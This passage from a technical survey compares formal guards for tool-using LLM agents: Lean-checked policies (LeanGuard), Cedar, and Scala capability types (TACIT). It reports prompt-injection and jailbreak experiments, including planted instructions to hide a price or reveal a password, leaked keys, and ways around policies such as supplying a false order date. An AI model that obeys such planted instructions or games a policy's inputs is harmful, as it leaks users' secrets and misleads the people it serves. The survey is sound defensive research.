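For every policy `P` and context `c`, if LeanGuard allows the call, `c` satisfies `P` as LeanLTL interprets it. Lean checks the proof of this when somebody builds the policy, so LeanGuard doesn't need to search for proofs while the agent is working. A script also rejects any theorem that depends on `sorry` or a nonstandard axiom.

The theorem is about decisions on contexts. Concluding from it that an agent can't do anything the policy denies requires two modelling assumptions. The facts in the context must be accurate, and every call that could have consequences must pass through LeanGuard.

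As with `OrderRefund`, a wrong entry in the database can let an unauthorized person pass the check. The record of events has to be accurate too. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which applies temporal rules to agents' past runs, concludes that rules about history can be enforced only if each recorded event comes from a trustworthy source.

Customers' confirmations are probably the hardest facts to record correctly. The theorem covers whether a matching, unused confirmation exists, but not how a conversation became a confirmation. If a customer agrees on condition that the difference stays under $20, the record has to include that limit. In the experiments, a separate model call stood in for the confirmation screen, and some of its records were wrong, for example because they omitted the customer's limit on the payment.

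The second assumption fails if the agent has another way to act. With command-line access, it might be able to change the database without calling the refund tool. LeanGuard can't determine what an arbitrary command will do, so it blocked all 2,728 commands that agents tried to run through one command-line tool.

### Customer-service tasks

The first experiment used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. Each business has a policy written in English. An AI tool drafted Lean versions of the policies, and people reviewed and corrected them before the experiment. The final 45 rules take up 583 lines and cover only the parts of the policies that a check on tool calls can enforce.

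Sankar and colleagues ran 278 tasks with each of five open Qwen models, which have between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters. Each agent worked without a guard, with LeanGuard giving bare denials, and with LeanGuard giving feedback (the failed rules and a hint). The models are much smaller than the leading ones, so the rates may differ for stronger agents.

| | No guard | Bare denial | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
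| Forbidden calls that ran and changed something | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Episodes flagged by a judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The unguarded agents' 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 episodes. This is a minimum, because the researchers couldn't tell afterwards whether a customer had given a valid confirmation. Across both guarded versions, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls. The most common reason was a lack of authority, usually because the customer hadn't confirmed a change or didn't own the order. Many other blocked calls used tools that belonged to the customer, such as settings on the customer's phone, or came before the agent had identified the customer. The agents also tried actions that were prohibited outright, such as cancelling nonrefundable airline tickets.

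The drop in completed tasks with feedback could be chance (p = 0.21), but the drop with bare denials probably isn't (p = 0.007). With feedback, success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% in the shop but rose slightly for the airline and the phone company. When the researchers repeated the official test tasks four times with one of the models, success in the shop fell from 86.9% to 75.0%. Part of the shop's drop may come from a Lean rule that lets an agent modify each order only once, which is stricter than the shop's written policy. The rule stopped 158 calls.

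Feedback helped agents recover from denials. With feedback, they later completed 48 of the actions that LeanGuard had first denied, compared with 34 without it, and they made fewer blocked calls.

### Zero violations by design

The zeros in the table follow from how LeanGuard works, as Sankar and colleagues acknowledge. LeanGuard runs only the calls that its policy allows, and the researchers used the same policy to count forbidden calls. The count would have been zero even if the policy had left out half of the shop's rules. Only a software failure could have raised it, so the zeros mainly confirm that the software worked.

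The same problem affects a comparison with two other guards. ToolSafe has a model assess each call, and Progent enforces symbolic restrictions on calls. Forbidden calls took effect in 2.0% of episodes without a guard, 1.6% with ToolSafe, 2.6% with Progent, and none with LeanGuard. But LeanGuard's rules defined which calls were forbidden, so no other guard could do better than it on that measure.

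The judge's results are better evidence of whether agents followed the English policy. The judge, a language model (Qwen3.8-27B), looked for executed calls that broke any part of that policy, including parts with no Lean rule. With LeanGuard's feedback, the share of episodes the judge flagged fell by about a third, from 9.7% to 6.5%, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002).

However, the judge has serious weaknesses. It is one of the five models in the experiment, so it graded some of its own work. It also had the dialogue but not all the facts that LeanGuard used. For example, it flagged 18 activations of phone roaming that LeanGuard had allowed because the simulator recorded that the line was abroad.

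The researchers sorted the 97 calls that the judge flagged in the version with feedback. In 60 of them, the Lean policy had a relevant rule, but the judge disagreed with LeanGuard about the facts, mostly about whether the customer had consented. The judge may have been right in some of these cases, since the simulated confirmation screen also made mistakes. Another 34 calls involved behaviour with no Lean rule, such as handing a customer to a human colleague too early, and the last three changed nothing. The review covered only flagged episodes, so it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

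### Attacks on an agent that can only read

The second experiment tested resistance to attack on DTap, a benchmark in which an attacker tries to make an agent do harm. A direct attack puts the harmful instruction in the request to the agent, while an indirect attack puts it in data that the agent reads. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

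Most of this loss comes from how the researchers set up the test. They gave the agent permission to read the customer's own records and public data, but no permission to change anything. The results for five of the seven areas show the effect, with percentages before and after adding LeanGuard:

| Area | Ordinary tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
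| Telecom | 75.1 → 75.3 | 55.1 → 2.4 | 13.0 → 1.2 |
| Customer service | 71.1 → 29.0 | 72.4 → 7.2 | 20.9 → 10.8 |
| Travel | 66.6 → 0.0 | 64.3 → 0.0 | 19.8 → 9.7 |
| Finance | 86.7 → 0.0 | 35.6 → 0.0 | 27.6 → 0.0 |
| Medical | 45.9 → 0.3 | 53.8 → 14.2 | 41.2 → 2.0 |
| All seven | 53.1 → 12.5 | 57.9 → 5.9 | 22.3 → 3.8 |

Telecom is the most informative row. Its ordinary tasks rarely require the agent to change anything, so the agent could still do its job while almost all the direct attacks failed. The finance row is weak evidence about LeanGuard's rules, because an agent with no tools would also have completed no tasks and made no harmful trades. In the medical area, LeanGuard denied the step that registers a patient. That denial alone accounts for 992 of the 1,918 ordinary tasks that agents completed only without the guard.

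A useful agent in a bank or travel agency must be able to make payments or bookings. The experiment doesn't measure how many attacks would succeed if the policy permitted such actions, and Sankar and colleagues warn that the read-only setup overstates the protection. The percentages also leave out 1,336 episodes without the guard and 1,832 with it, mostly because the conversation had become too long or the benchmark's judge had failed.

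LeanGuard can't prevent harm that consists only of words. With the guard in place, 289 attacks still succeeded, though LeanGuard hadn't allowed a call that changed anything in any of them. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a false statement about a bill or a diagnosis. For attacks that the benchmark judged only by the agent's text, the success rate fell from 41.0% to 30.2%.

### Repairs with a proof

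When LeanGuard denies a call because of one wrong argument, Lean can search for a corrected call and prove that the policy allows it. Suppose an account has a budget of 100, of which the agent has already spent 60, and the agent asks to spend another 70. A repair is an element of a subtype:

```lean
abbrev Repair (budget spent asked : Nat) :=
  { amount : Nat // amount ≤ asked ∧ spent + amount ≤ budget }

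def fix : Repair 100 60 70 := ⟨40, by decide⟩
```

The condition has two parts. The first describes which changes preserve what the user wanted, here by allowing any smaller amount. The second, `spent + amount ≤ budget`, is the policy. The first part again depends on someone's idea of the user's intent. Spending 0 would also satisfy this type, and so would spending 40 on something that costs exactly 70 and can't be bought in part. LeanGuard tries up to 32 candidates in order of preference and returns the first one with a proof.

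Sankar and colleagues tested the search on 1,613 denials recorded in the customer-service experiment. Only 252 of these came from wrong argument values. Changing the arguments couldn't fix the others, because the call first needed something else, such as an earlier step or the customer's approval, or because the agent shouldn't have made it at all. Lean found and proved a repair for 88 of the 252, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Of these repairs, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method and 18 replaced a travel certificate with a card as payment for a flight change.

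The agents never received these repairs, because the researchers ran the search afterwards. In 22 cases the agent had later made the same correction on its own, and it completed the task in 16 of those, compared with only seven of the other 66. This suggests that the repairs were often right, but an agent that can correct its own call is probably also better at the rest of the task.

### The Lean-Agent Protocol

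Sankar and colleagues cite the Lean-Agent Protocol, an earlier proposal from April 2026 for checking financial firms' agents with Lean. Aristotle, an AI model from the company Harmonic, translates a firm's own rules and the regulators' rules from English into Lean axioms. Each action an agent proposes becomes a conjecture that the action complies with these axioms, and the action goes ahead only if Lean's kernel accepts a proof of that conjecture. The protocol is supposed to provide mathematical certainty of compliance within microseconds, but several of its steps have problems.

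The translation can be wrong even when Lean accepts it. Suppose a regulation forbids a client's orders from exceeding the client's credit limit. If Aristotle writes `limit ≤ orders` instead of `orders ≤ limit`, the line compiles, and Lean will then accept valid proofs for orders that the regulation forbids. Models make such autoformalisation errors often enough that tools like claimcheck exist to find them. The proposal addresses one version of the problem, in which the model gives a restricted action the Lean name of a permitted one, with a fixed table that links financial terms to Lean names. The table would keep the names consistent but would not catch a reversed inequality or a missing condition. A planned trial phase, in which the firm compares Lean's results with the decisions of human compliance staff before the system controls anything, would be more likely to expose these errors.

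Writing the rules as axioms creates a second danger. Company rules often conflict, and with axioms a conflict permits everything:

```lean
structure Trade where
  amount   : Nat
  isOption : Bool

axiom Allowed : Trade → Prop
axiom small     : ∀ t : Trade, t.amount ≤ 100 → Allowed t
axiom noOptions : ∀ t : Trade, t.isOption = true → ¬ Allowed t

theorem anything (t : Trade) : Allowed t :=
  absurd (small ⟨50, true⟩ (by decide)) (noOptions ⟨50, true⟩ rfl)
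```

One rule permits all trades up to 100, and the other prohibits options, a type of financial contract. A person would understand that the prohibition takes priority. But under these rules an option trade of 50 is both allowed and not allowed, and from this contradiction Lean can prove that any trade is allowed. The command `#print axioms` would give no warning, since it would list only the firm's own rules, which are expected there. LeanGuard avoids this problem by writing its rules as definitions, which can't make Lean's logic inconsistent. If a permit and a forbid both hold for a call, the decision formula denies the call.

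The proposal also describes Lean's answer as binary, either a proof or a refutation. But tactics search for proofs (Pant, 2026, *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*), and a failed search is not a refutation, which requires a proof of the opposite statement. If the search fails, the action may break a rule, or the tactic may have missed a proof that exists.

Blocking an action after a failed search is still cautious, but the explanation given for the block can be wrong. Under the proposal, an AI model would turn Lean's error message into the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. An applicant might receive a false reason for a refusal that happened only because the search ran out of time. LeanGuard doesn't have this problem when it decides whether to allow a call, because its rules are functions that compute true, false or an error. Only its repairs depend on a search,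 and the researchers note that a failed search doesn't show that no repair exists.

The protocol's figure of about 5 microseconds per verification comes from a different kind of system, described in *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, an AWS post about Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. It is the average time a Lean program took to evaluate one test input, which involves no proof. Checking all of Cedar's proofs and compiling its Lean code took 185 seconds. A fairer comparison is LeanGuard's search for repairs, where Lean took a median of 8 milliseconds to check an already-found proof, 1,600 times the protocol's figure.

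### How Amazon's Cedar uses Lean

Cedar policies determine which users may do what with which data. Like a LeanGuard policy, a Cedar policy set consists of permits and forbids. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit applies and no forbid does, so it denies any request that no permit covers.

Amazon doesn't run the Lean version of Cedar for its customers. As Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, explain, its developers maintain a short, readable model in Lean and a faster program in Rust. They prove theorems about the model and test whether the program behaves in the same way. One theorem, in much simplified form, is:

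```lean
def authorize (permits forbids : List Bool) : Bool :=
  permits.any id && !forbids.any id

theorem forbidWins (permits forbids : List Bool)
    (h : forbids.any id = true) : authorize permits forbids = false := by
  simp only [authorize, h, Bool.not_true, Bool.and_false]
```

Each list contains the results of evaluating the policies on a request. If any forbid policy applies, Cedar denies the request, no matter how many permit policies apply. The developers also proved that the order of the policies makes no difference, that evaluation always ends, and that a policy can't cause a type error if it has passed Cedar's validator, which checks policies before use. In 2024 the model had 1,673 lines and the proofs had 5,714.

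These theorems don't cover the Rust program directly. To connect the two, the developers generate random policies and requests and compare the answers from Lean and Rust. According to Pant, they run about 100 million such tests a night. By 2024, work on the proofs had exposed four bugs and random testing another 21. Testing had missed one of the four because random generation was extremely unlikely to produce the input on which the validator never finished. Testing also missed an error in how the Rust program handled group membership, which is a basic part of many access rules. Disselkoen and colleagues chose this method because they considered the tools for proving Rust code correct too limited at the time. Those tools have since improved a great deal, as the work on SymCrypt and curve25519-dalek shows.

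AWS now also uses Cedar to check AI agents' tool calls, through a service it opened to all customers on March 3, 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway outside the agent intercepts each call and checks it against the Cedar policies. Customers can write their rules in English, and a language model translates them into Cedar.

The service then looks for signs of a bad translation. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a policy that permits refunds for customers whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum". No customer has both tiers, so the policy permits nothing, and its author presumably meant "or". Another policy permits discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which includes every order. An analysis program detects both mistakes by turning each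 policy into a logical formula for an SMT solver. It can also compare two versions of a policy and report whether the new one allows more.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves in Lean that five such analyses are correct. If an analysis reports that a policy denies everything, no well-formed request can pass, and if it reports an exception, that exception is real. The proofs assume that the solver is correct. As with the rest of Cedar, customers use a Rust version, which the developers test every day against the Lean one. A demonstration tool found possible mistakes in three of eight sample applications.

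This protects against vacuous policies but not against most other gaps between a policy and its author's intent. If a manager asks for a refund limit of $100 and the model writes $1,000, the policy still permits some refunds and denies others, so the error goes undetected. Comparing two versions could expose it, but only if somebody already has a correct version.

Cedar is easier to analyse than LeanGuard's language because it leaves out more. It has no loops and keeps no state, so a policy can't look up earlier calls. To enforce a limit of one exchange per order, the shop's own software would have to count the exchanges for each order and include that count in each request.

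The two systems also treat errors in opposite ways. According to Cedar's documentation, a policy that fails to evaluate has no effect on the decision. This is safe for a permit but can be dangerous for a forbid. One of Amazon's examples permits refunds below $500 and forbids any refund more than 90 days after the order. If a request arrived without an order date, the forbid would produce an error, Cedar would ignore it, and the permit would let the refund through. LeanGuard would deny the same request. Cedar's validator prevents such cases if every request has the form that the policy's author declared. But it guarantees only the absence of type errors, and a policy can also fail when a calculation exceeds the largest number Cedar can represent.

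The order date in that example is another weakness. AWS distinguishes between facts such as a customer's tier, which come from the login system, and a tool's inputs, which the language model writes. The order date is an input, so an agent could satisfy the 90-day rule by giving the wrong date for an old order, and all the theorems about Cedar would still be true. LeanGuard takes such facts from the shop's database, which is safer as long as the database is right.

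## TACIT and capability types for agent code

LeanGuard decides on tool calls one at a time, which makes some leaks hard to prevent. Suppose a company asks an agent to summarise the changes between two confidential contracts, and the agent runs on another company's language model. The agent is allowed to read files, and it has to send text to the model to work. Each action is harmless alone, but reading a contract and then sending its text to the model leaks it. A rule against sending anything after reading a contract would prevent the leak, but it would also prevent the agent from writing the summary.

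*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called TACIT. The agent writes a program for its task in Scala, a general-purpose language that Martin Odersky designed, and a compiler rejects the program if it could use a resource that it was not given.

An experimental Scala feature called capture checking lets a type mention program variables, which is a limited form of dependent type. Such a type can name the file that a function writes to, but it can't specify anything about the file's contents or whether the function's result is right. Scala is not a proof assistant, since it has no kernel for checking proofs and Scala programmers don't normally write any.

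### Capabilities and capture sets

A capability is an ordinary value that a program needs in order to do something, such as a file handle for writing to a file. Code that has no handle can't write. In Scala, the type of a function records which capabilities the function may use:

```scala
val save = (s: String) => log.write(s)   // String ->{log} Unit
val size = (s: String) => s.length       // String -> Int
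```

The first function takes a text, writes it to the file `log` and returns `Unit`, Scala's type for no meaningful value. The names in braces are its capture set. The second function has an empty capture set, so it is pure, meaning it can only compute a result. A pure function can be used wherever the program allows one with capabilities, but not the reverse. A capture set includes every capability the function might use, so a function that writes to `log` only in some cases still has `log` in its set.

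A Lean programmer could get a similar effect with an ordinary dependent type:

```lean
inductive Prog (allowed : List String) (α : Type) where
  | done (result : α)
  | use  (cap : String) (ok : cap ∈ allowed) (next : Prog allowed α)

theorem noEffects {α : Type} : (p : Prog [] α) → ∃ r, p = .done r
  | .done r     => ⟨r, rfl⟩
  | .use _ ok _ => nomatch ok
```

A `Prog` either returns a result or uses a capability and continues, and each use needs a proof that the capability is on the allowed list. If the list is empty, no such proof exists, so the program can only return a result. In Scala, the compiler infers the capture sets, and the programmer writes normal code instead of a description of it.

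Capture sets also limit how long a program can keep a capability. TACIT gives access to a folder only within one block of code. If the block returned a function that still used the folder, the function's type would have to mention a variable that doesn't exist outside the block, so the compiler rejects the code.

### Why one contract program compiles and another doesn't

TACIT wraps the text of a confidential file in a container called `Classified`. The main way to work with the text inside is the method `map`, which applies a function to it and wraps the result again:

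```scala
trait Classified[+T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The plain arrow in `T -> U` means that `map` accepts only pure functions. A similar method, `flatMap`, is for functions whose result is already wrapped. With these, and a pure function `diff` that compares two texts, an agent could write the contract program as follows:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/work") {
  val before  = readClassified("/work/secret/2025.txt")
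  val after   = readClassified("/work/secret/2026.txt")
  val changes = before.flatMap(a => after.map(b => diff(a, b)))
  val summary = chat(changes.map(d => s"Summarise these changes: $d"))
  writeClassified("/work/secret/summary.txt", summary)
}
```

`chat` sends the wrapped text to an auxiliary language model that the company trusts, such as one on its own computers, and returns a wrapped answer. The agent's own model writes the program without receiving the contracts. If the program prints the summary, the user sees the text on a separate channel, while the agent receives only `Classified(****)`.

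Now suppose an instruction planted somewhere persuades the agent to add these lines to the block:

```scala
  val notes = access("/work/notes.txt")
  changes.map { d =>
    notes.write(d)
    d
  }
```

The file `notes.txt` is not confidential, so the agent could read it later and pass the text to its model. But the function in braces has the type `String ->{notes} String`, and `map` requires `String -> String`. The compiler reports that `notes` cannot flow into the empty capture set, so none of the program runs. Opening a new folder inside `map` would fail too, because that also needs a capability. Odersky and colleagues reproduce compiler errors from real agent runs, including one where the agent tried to print a GitHub key from inside `map`.

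The check doesn't depend on why the agent wrote the bad line. It also covers every possible contract, since the compiler never looks at the text. A sandbox that limits which files and websites a program can reach would miss this leak, because the program uses only files it is allowed to use.

### What the guarantee assumes

The trusted base consists of the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the runtime that executes the programs, and the auxiliary model.

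*What's in the Box* (2025) contains a Lean soundness proof for a small core of capture checking, and *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) contains one for a related system, with about 10,000 lines of Lean and no `sorry`. Neither proof covers the compiler itself, which could contain mistakes absent from the idealised core. Full Scala also has features, such as unchecked type conversions, that can prevent the compiler from tracking a capability. A restricted version called safe mode forbids these in agents' code, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet proved that it provides all its intended guarantees. According to the project's README, lampepfl's *TACIT*, the software currently only approximates safe mode by searching programs for forbidden patterns, which is a much weaker check. The developers plan to switch to Scala's official safe mode.

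As Scala's *Safe Mode* explains, library authors who need the forbidden features can mark a module `@assumeSafe`. Agents may then use the module even though the compiler hasn't checked it against the restrictions. The annotation works much like an axiom in Lean, since the author has to make sure by other means that the module is safe.

The auxiliary model is the easiest part to get wrong. `chat` is typed as pure, although calling it sends the text to another program. This is safe only if the model neither stores the text nor passes it on. An administrator enters the model's address in the settings, and any service with a standard interface will work. If the address belongs to an outside provider, every program still compiles and the provider receives every contract. The administrator also lists the confidential folders, and TACIT returns files from any other folder as plain text. The agent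 must have no way to act outside TACIT, so lampepfl recommends switching off the agent's built-in tools for files, commands and web access.

Even if all this is right, some information can leak. A program could take longer when a contract contains a certain word, and an observer could learn one bit from the delay. External commands run outside Scala's checks, so TACIT can only limit which ones a program may start.

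The types also don't guarantee that the summary is true. "Nothing has changed" is a valid `String`, whatever the contracts contain. A dishonest supplier could hide a sentence in the new contract telling any AI reader not to mention the higher price. The sentence can't redirect the agent, which never receives it, but the auxiliary model does and might follow it. The program would still compile and leak nothing, but the user would get a misleading summary.

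### Leaks with and without the wrapper

To test TACIT, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a sample software project with a secret folder of keys, a database and internal documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 planted instructions, such as a fake error message that asked for a password. Another 11 tasks were malicious requests from the user, who in some cases posed as an administrator in an emergency. Each agent did every task twice, once with the secrets in `Classified` and once with them as plain text. The table shows how often a secret appeared in the agent's output.

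| Model | Attack | Trials | Leaks with plain text | Leaks with `Classified` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Planted instruction | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Malicious request | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Planted instruction | 120 | 3 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Malicious request | 11 | 8 | 0 |

These zeros are better evidence than LeanGuard's. LeanGuard's violations were defined by the same policy it enforced, whereas here the researchers looked for secret text in the output, so they could have caught a leak caused by a hole in the compiler or library. But only 13 of the 262 trials leaked without the wrapper. In the other 249, the model didn't leak the secret even without the wrapper, so those trials reveal little about the types. The attacks also didn't include a systematic search for holes in capture checking, which a determined attacker would try.

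The agents also completed more of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper. Claude's rate rose from 83.3% to 99.2% and MiniMax's from 88.3% to 90.0%. Claude's gain may be an artefact, because with plain text it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, report a harder test of a similar system in Haskell, another language with strict control of side effects. Their system labels data with who may see it and which sources influenced it, and checks some of these labels while the program runs. They call TACIT's version of this "a limited form of IFC" (information-flow control). They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions, and found that four recent models resisted all 105 attacks in its Slack tasks without protection. So they simulated the worst case by replacing the prompt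 of any helper agent that read a planted instruction with the text it had read. Up to 42% of 735 attacks then succeeded without the system's protection, depending on the model, and none succeeded with it. The protection also blocked legitimate work, reducing the number of completed tasks by 33% to 44%.

### How well agents work in Scala

A safe language is of little use if models can't write it. Odersky and colleagues compared agents that wrote Scala with agents that made ordinary tool calls on the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that LeanGuard also used. The percentages of tasks completed, averaged over ten runs, were:

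| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, Scala | Shop, tool calls | Shop, Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8 | 45.2 | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4 | 61.0 | 75.1 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 74.6 | 75.5 |

The agents did slightly better in Scala, which the researchers attribute to clearer data formats and helpful error messages. At most 8% of the programs needed another attempt to compile. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs to fix, MiniMax's success rate fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

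None of the data in the customer-service tasks was classified, so these results show that models can write typed Scala but not how much classified data would hinder them. The AgentDojo results are more relevant, because most of the data there arrives wrapped. TACIT stopped every attack but one, in which the agent quoted a hotel review that recommended a different hotel. The user was allowed to see the review, so no secret leaked. Agents completed between 40% and 69% of the tasks, depending on the area and the model.

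Odersky and colleagues compare these figures with published ones for CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks data while a program runs, and describe the two as comparable, but they differ widely in individual areas. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the general office tasks and CaMeL 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%. Without figures for unprotected agents, the comparison doesn't show how much either defence lowers completion rates.

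*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same group, did worse. Each step of an agent's work is a gap in a Scala program with a declared result type, and a model fills the gap while the program runs. The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. If a piece subtracts 50 from a balance and then returns text where the program needs a number, the subtraction never happens. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA completed 76.0% of 392 τ²-bench tasks, compared with 90.0% for ordinary tool calls. That 14-point loss is large, though the paper calls the results "on par". On the shop tasks, where the gap was 22 points, the compiler rejected 22.4% of the model's code. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have seen much less Scala than Python in training.

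### The case for lighter types

Odersky and colleagues accept that a full specification could in principle make an agent's behaviour verifiable, but argue that such specifications are often unavailable or impractical and that types are "a lightweight middle ground". The intent gap supports their argument. CLEVER reports difficulty in specifying short exercises correctly, and few people could write down what makes a contract summary good. The rule "This text must not leave the company" is much easier to state, and it stays the same whether the agent is summarising, translating or searching the contracts.

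TACIT also takes little work to reuse. Its core library has about 1,000 lines, which experts write once. The descriptions of the airline's and the shop's tools take a few hundred lines each, mostly copied from existing descriptions in another format. According to Scala Days' *Making the AI agents safe with Scala*, EPFL (the Swiss university where Odersky works) and the company VirtusLab are now building a general-purpose agent on TACIT.

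Researchers who prefer Lean provide some support for the argument. *Lean4Agent* (2026), which models agents' workflows with dependent types, observes that most AI work with Lean has been in areas with precise specifications, and that agents' behaviour is different.

The main weakness of capability types is that an agent can do harm with the capabilities it needs. TACIT's version of the AgentDojo banking tasks includes this function:

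```scala
def sendMoney(recipient: String, amount: Double,
              subject: String, date: String): MessageResult
```

An agent that pays bills must be able to call a payment function, and the function's type allows any amount to any recipient. An airline's `cancelReservation` likewise accepts any reservation number, including another customer's. In LACUNA's AgentDojo tests, eight of 1,898 attacks succeeded. Zhao and colleagues note that their types can't stop an attacker who gets the model to misuse a capability that its task requires. They also warn that "well-typed is not correct", since a program can compile and still call the wrong tool.

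### Types that state what an output must achieve

Richer types could close some of these gaps. Meijer, in *Guardians of the Agents*, argues for formally verifying agents' workflows, and *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) makes the case for doing this in Lean. In Lean, conditions on each step can refer to the actual data that the step receives and produces. For the contracts, a type might require a correct list of changed clauses:

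```lean
structure Report (old new : Nat → String) (clauses : List Nat) where
  changed  : List Nat
  complete : ∀ n, n ∈ changed ↔ n ∈ clauses ∧ old n ≠ new n
  summary  : String
```

`old n` and `new n` are the texts of clause `n` in the two contracts. A clause is on the list exactly when its text differs, so nobody can hide the higher price by leaving its clause off. The summary can still be any text, but the reader can compare it with a list that is guaranteed to be complete. This works because "changed" has a simple definition, unlike "changed in a way that matters to us". A list that includes every corrected comma may be too long to help.

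Scala may gain some of this expressive power. Bovel, Kunčak and Odersky (2026), in *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala*, add types with conditions, similar to Lean's subtypes, in a prototype of the compiler. A refund function could have this type:

```scala
def refund(paid: Int): {r: Int with 0 <= r && r <= paid}
```

The guarantee is weaker than in Lean. A function has this type if any number it returns meets the condition, so a function that runs forever also has it. The prototype's solver also assumes, without checking, that any function a programmer uses in a condition is pure and eventually returns a result. Bovel and colleagues used Rocq to prove that a small core of the design is sound, and they suggest that capture checking could later enforce purity.

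Zhou and colleagues use types to control where an output comes from. In their example, an agent compiles a bibliography in which every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create a value of type `Trusted Bib`, and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts only values of that type. The agent can sort and select entries but can't invent one. It can still choose irrelevant papers, and the type doesn't guarantee that DBLP is right.

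Which types are worth writing depends on how clearly someone can state the goal and how much harm a wrong output would do. A limit on a payment takes one line and prevents an expensive mistake, so a bank that gives an agent `sendMoney` has little reason to omit it. A full definition of a good summary would take far more effort and probably be wrong. Policy checks and capture checking can also work together, because every action in TACIT passes through its library. Odersky and colleagues suggest attaching further checks there, such as limits on how often an agent may act, but leave this to future work. A policy like LeanGuard's could then decide whether a payment is allowed, while capture checking keeps confidential text out of the payment's subject line.

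## Prose answers and the attempt to define "safe" as a type

A limit on a payment is easy to write as a type because "at most 80" has an exact meaning. But much of what AI models produce is prose, such as an answer to a medical question, and people mainly want it to be correct and harmless. In *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls*, a talk for software engineers, Meijer (2026) presents a type for a model whose answers are always safe to show the problem with such a type.

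### Meijer's contract

In this type, a model is a function. It takes a question with a proof that the question is proper, and returns an answer with a proof that the answer is safe. In Lean:

```lean
opaque Proper : String → Prop
opaque Safe   : String → Prop

def Contract : Type :=
  (q : String) → Proper q → { a : String // Safe a }
```

`Proper` and `Safe` are predicates, which are properties that a value may or may not have. The keyword `opaque` declares them without giving their meaning. Lean accepts all three declarations because checking the type only requires that each predicate turn a text into a proposition. But without a definition, nobody can prove or disprove `Safe "Hello"`, so even a harmless greeting can't pass.

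A developer in a hurry could replace the first two lines with definitions that are always true:

```lean
def Proper (_ : String) : Prop := True
def Safe   (_ : String) : Prop := True

def wrap (llm : String → String) : Contract :=
  fun q _ => ⟨llm q, trivial⟩
```

Now every model satisfies the contract, including one that answers every question with bomb-making instructions. `trivial` is Lean's proof of `True`, and `#print axioms wrap` lists nothing suspicious. The specification is vacuous, but its type looks the same as before.

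Meijer considers it impossible to prove that an answer is safe, because safety in the everyday sense isn't a mathematical property. He says this is why so many companies use language models to judge other models' answers. Still, developers can replace "safe" with a narrower but nontrivial predicate.

### Rules about form

Some predicates depend only on the characters in an answer, so a program can evaluate them. For example, `(a.splitOn "bomb").length = 1` holds if the text `a` doesn't contain "bomb". This rule blocks a history of the atomic bomb but allows bomb-making instructions that call the device something else. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer lists false positives among the problems with filtering a model's output, and adds that cultures differ in what they consider inappropriate.

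Software can also prevent a model from producing badly formed text. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. In constrained decoding, a program checks each token the model proposes and rejects it if no continuation could make the text valid, and the model then proposes another. AI companies use this method to make answers fit a JSON schema, which specifies the fields of a record and the type of each field.

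Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, extended constrained decoding from grammar to types. They used TypeScript, whose types are much simpler than Lean's. In one example, the code so far was `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs a string. CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is grammatical but has the wrong type. Their program searches for operations that turn a number into a string and finds `.toString()`, so it rejects the original continuation and allows that one.

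The method matters because only about 6% of the compilation errors in the models' code were syntax errors. With type constraints, six open models made 75% fewer compilation errors on one set of exercises and 52% fewer on another. The number of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% when the models wrote programs from descriptions and 5.0% when they translated them from Python, partly because most programs already compiled without the constraints. Of 26 programs by Gemma 2 27B that compiled only with the constraints, nine still did the wrong thing.

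The guarantee also applies only to programs that the model finishes. In one case, the constraints stopped CodeLlama from sorting a number, which has no `sort` operation. The model converted the number to text and then kept adding operations without completing the program.

In another example, a model wrote a function that searched for a divisor but didn't return a value if it found none. The constraints forced the model to add a statement, and it added `return 1`, which was correct, but `return 0` would also have had the right type. A schema for prose answers has the same limitation. If an airline requires each answer to contain a true-or-false field `allowed` and a text field `reason`, its website can always display the answer, but the value of `allowed` can still be wrong and the reason can be nonsense.

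### Figures that must match a record

Another kind of predicate concerns where part of an answer came from. The bibliography type described earlier, for example, accepted only entries fetched from a trusted database. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) applies the idea to numbers in prose. The name refers to Necula's proof-carrying code, but the method uses a simple program instead of a proof assistant.

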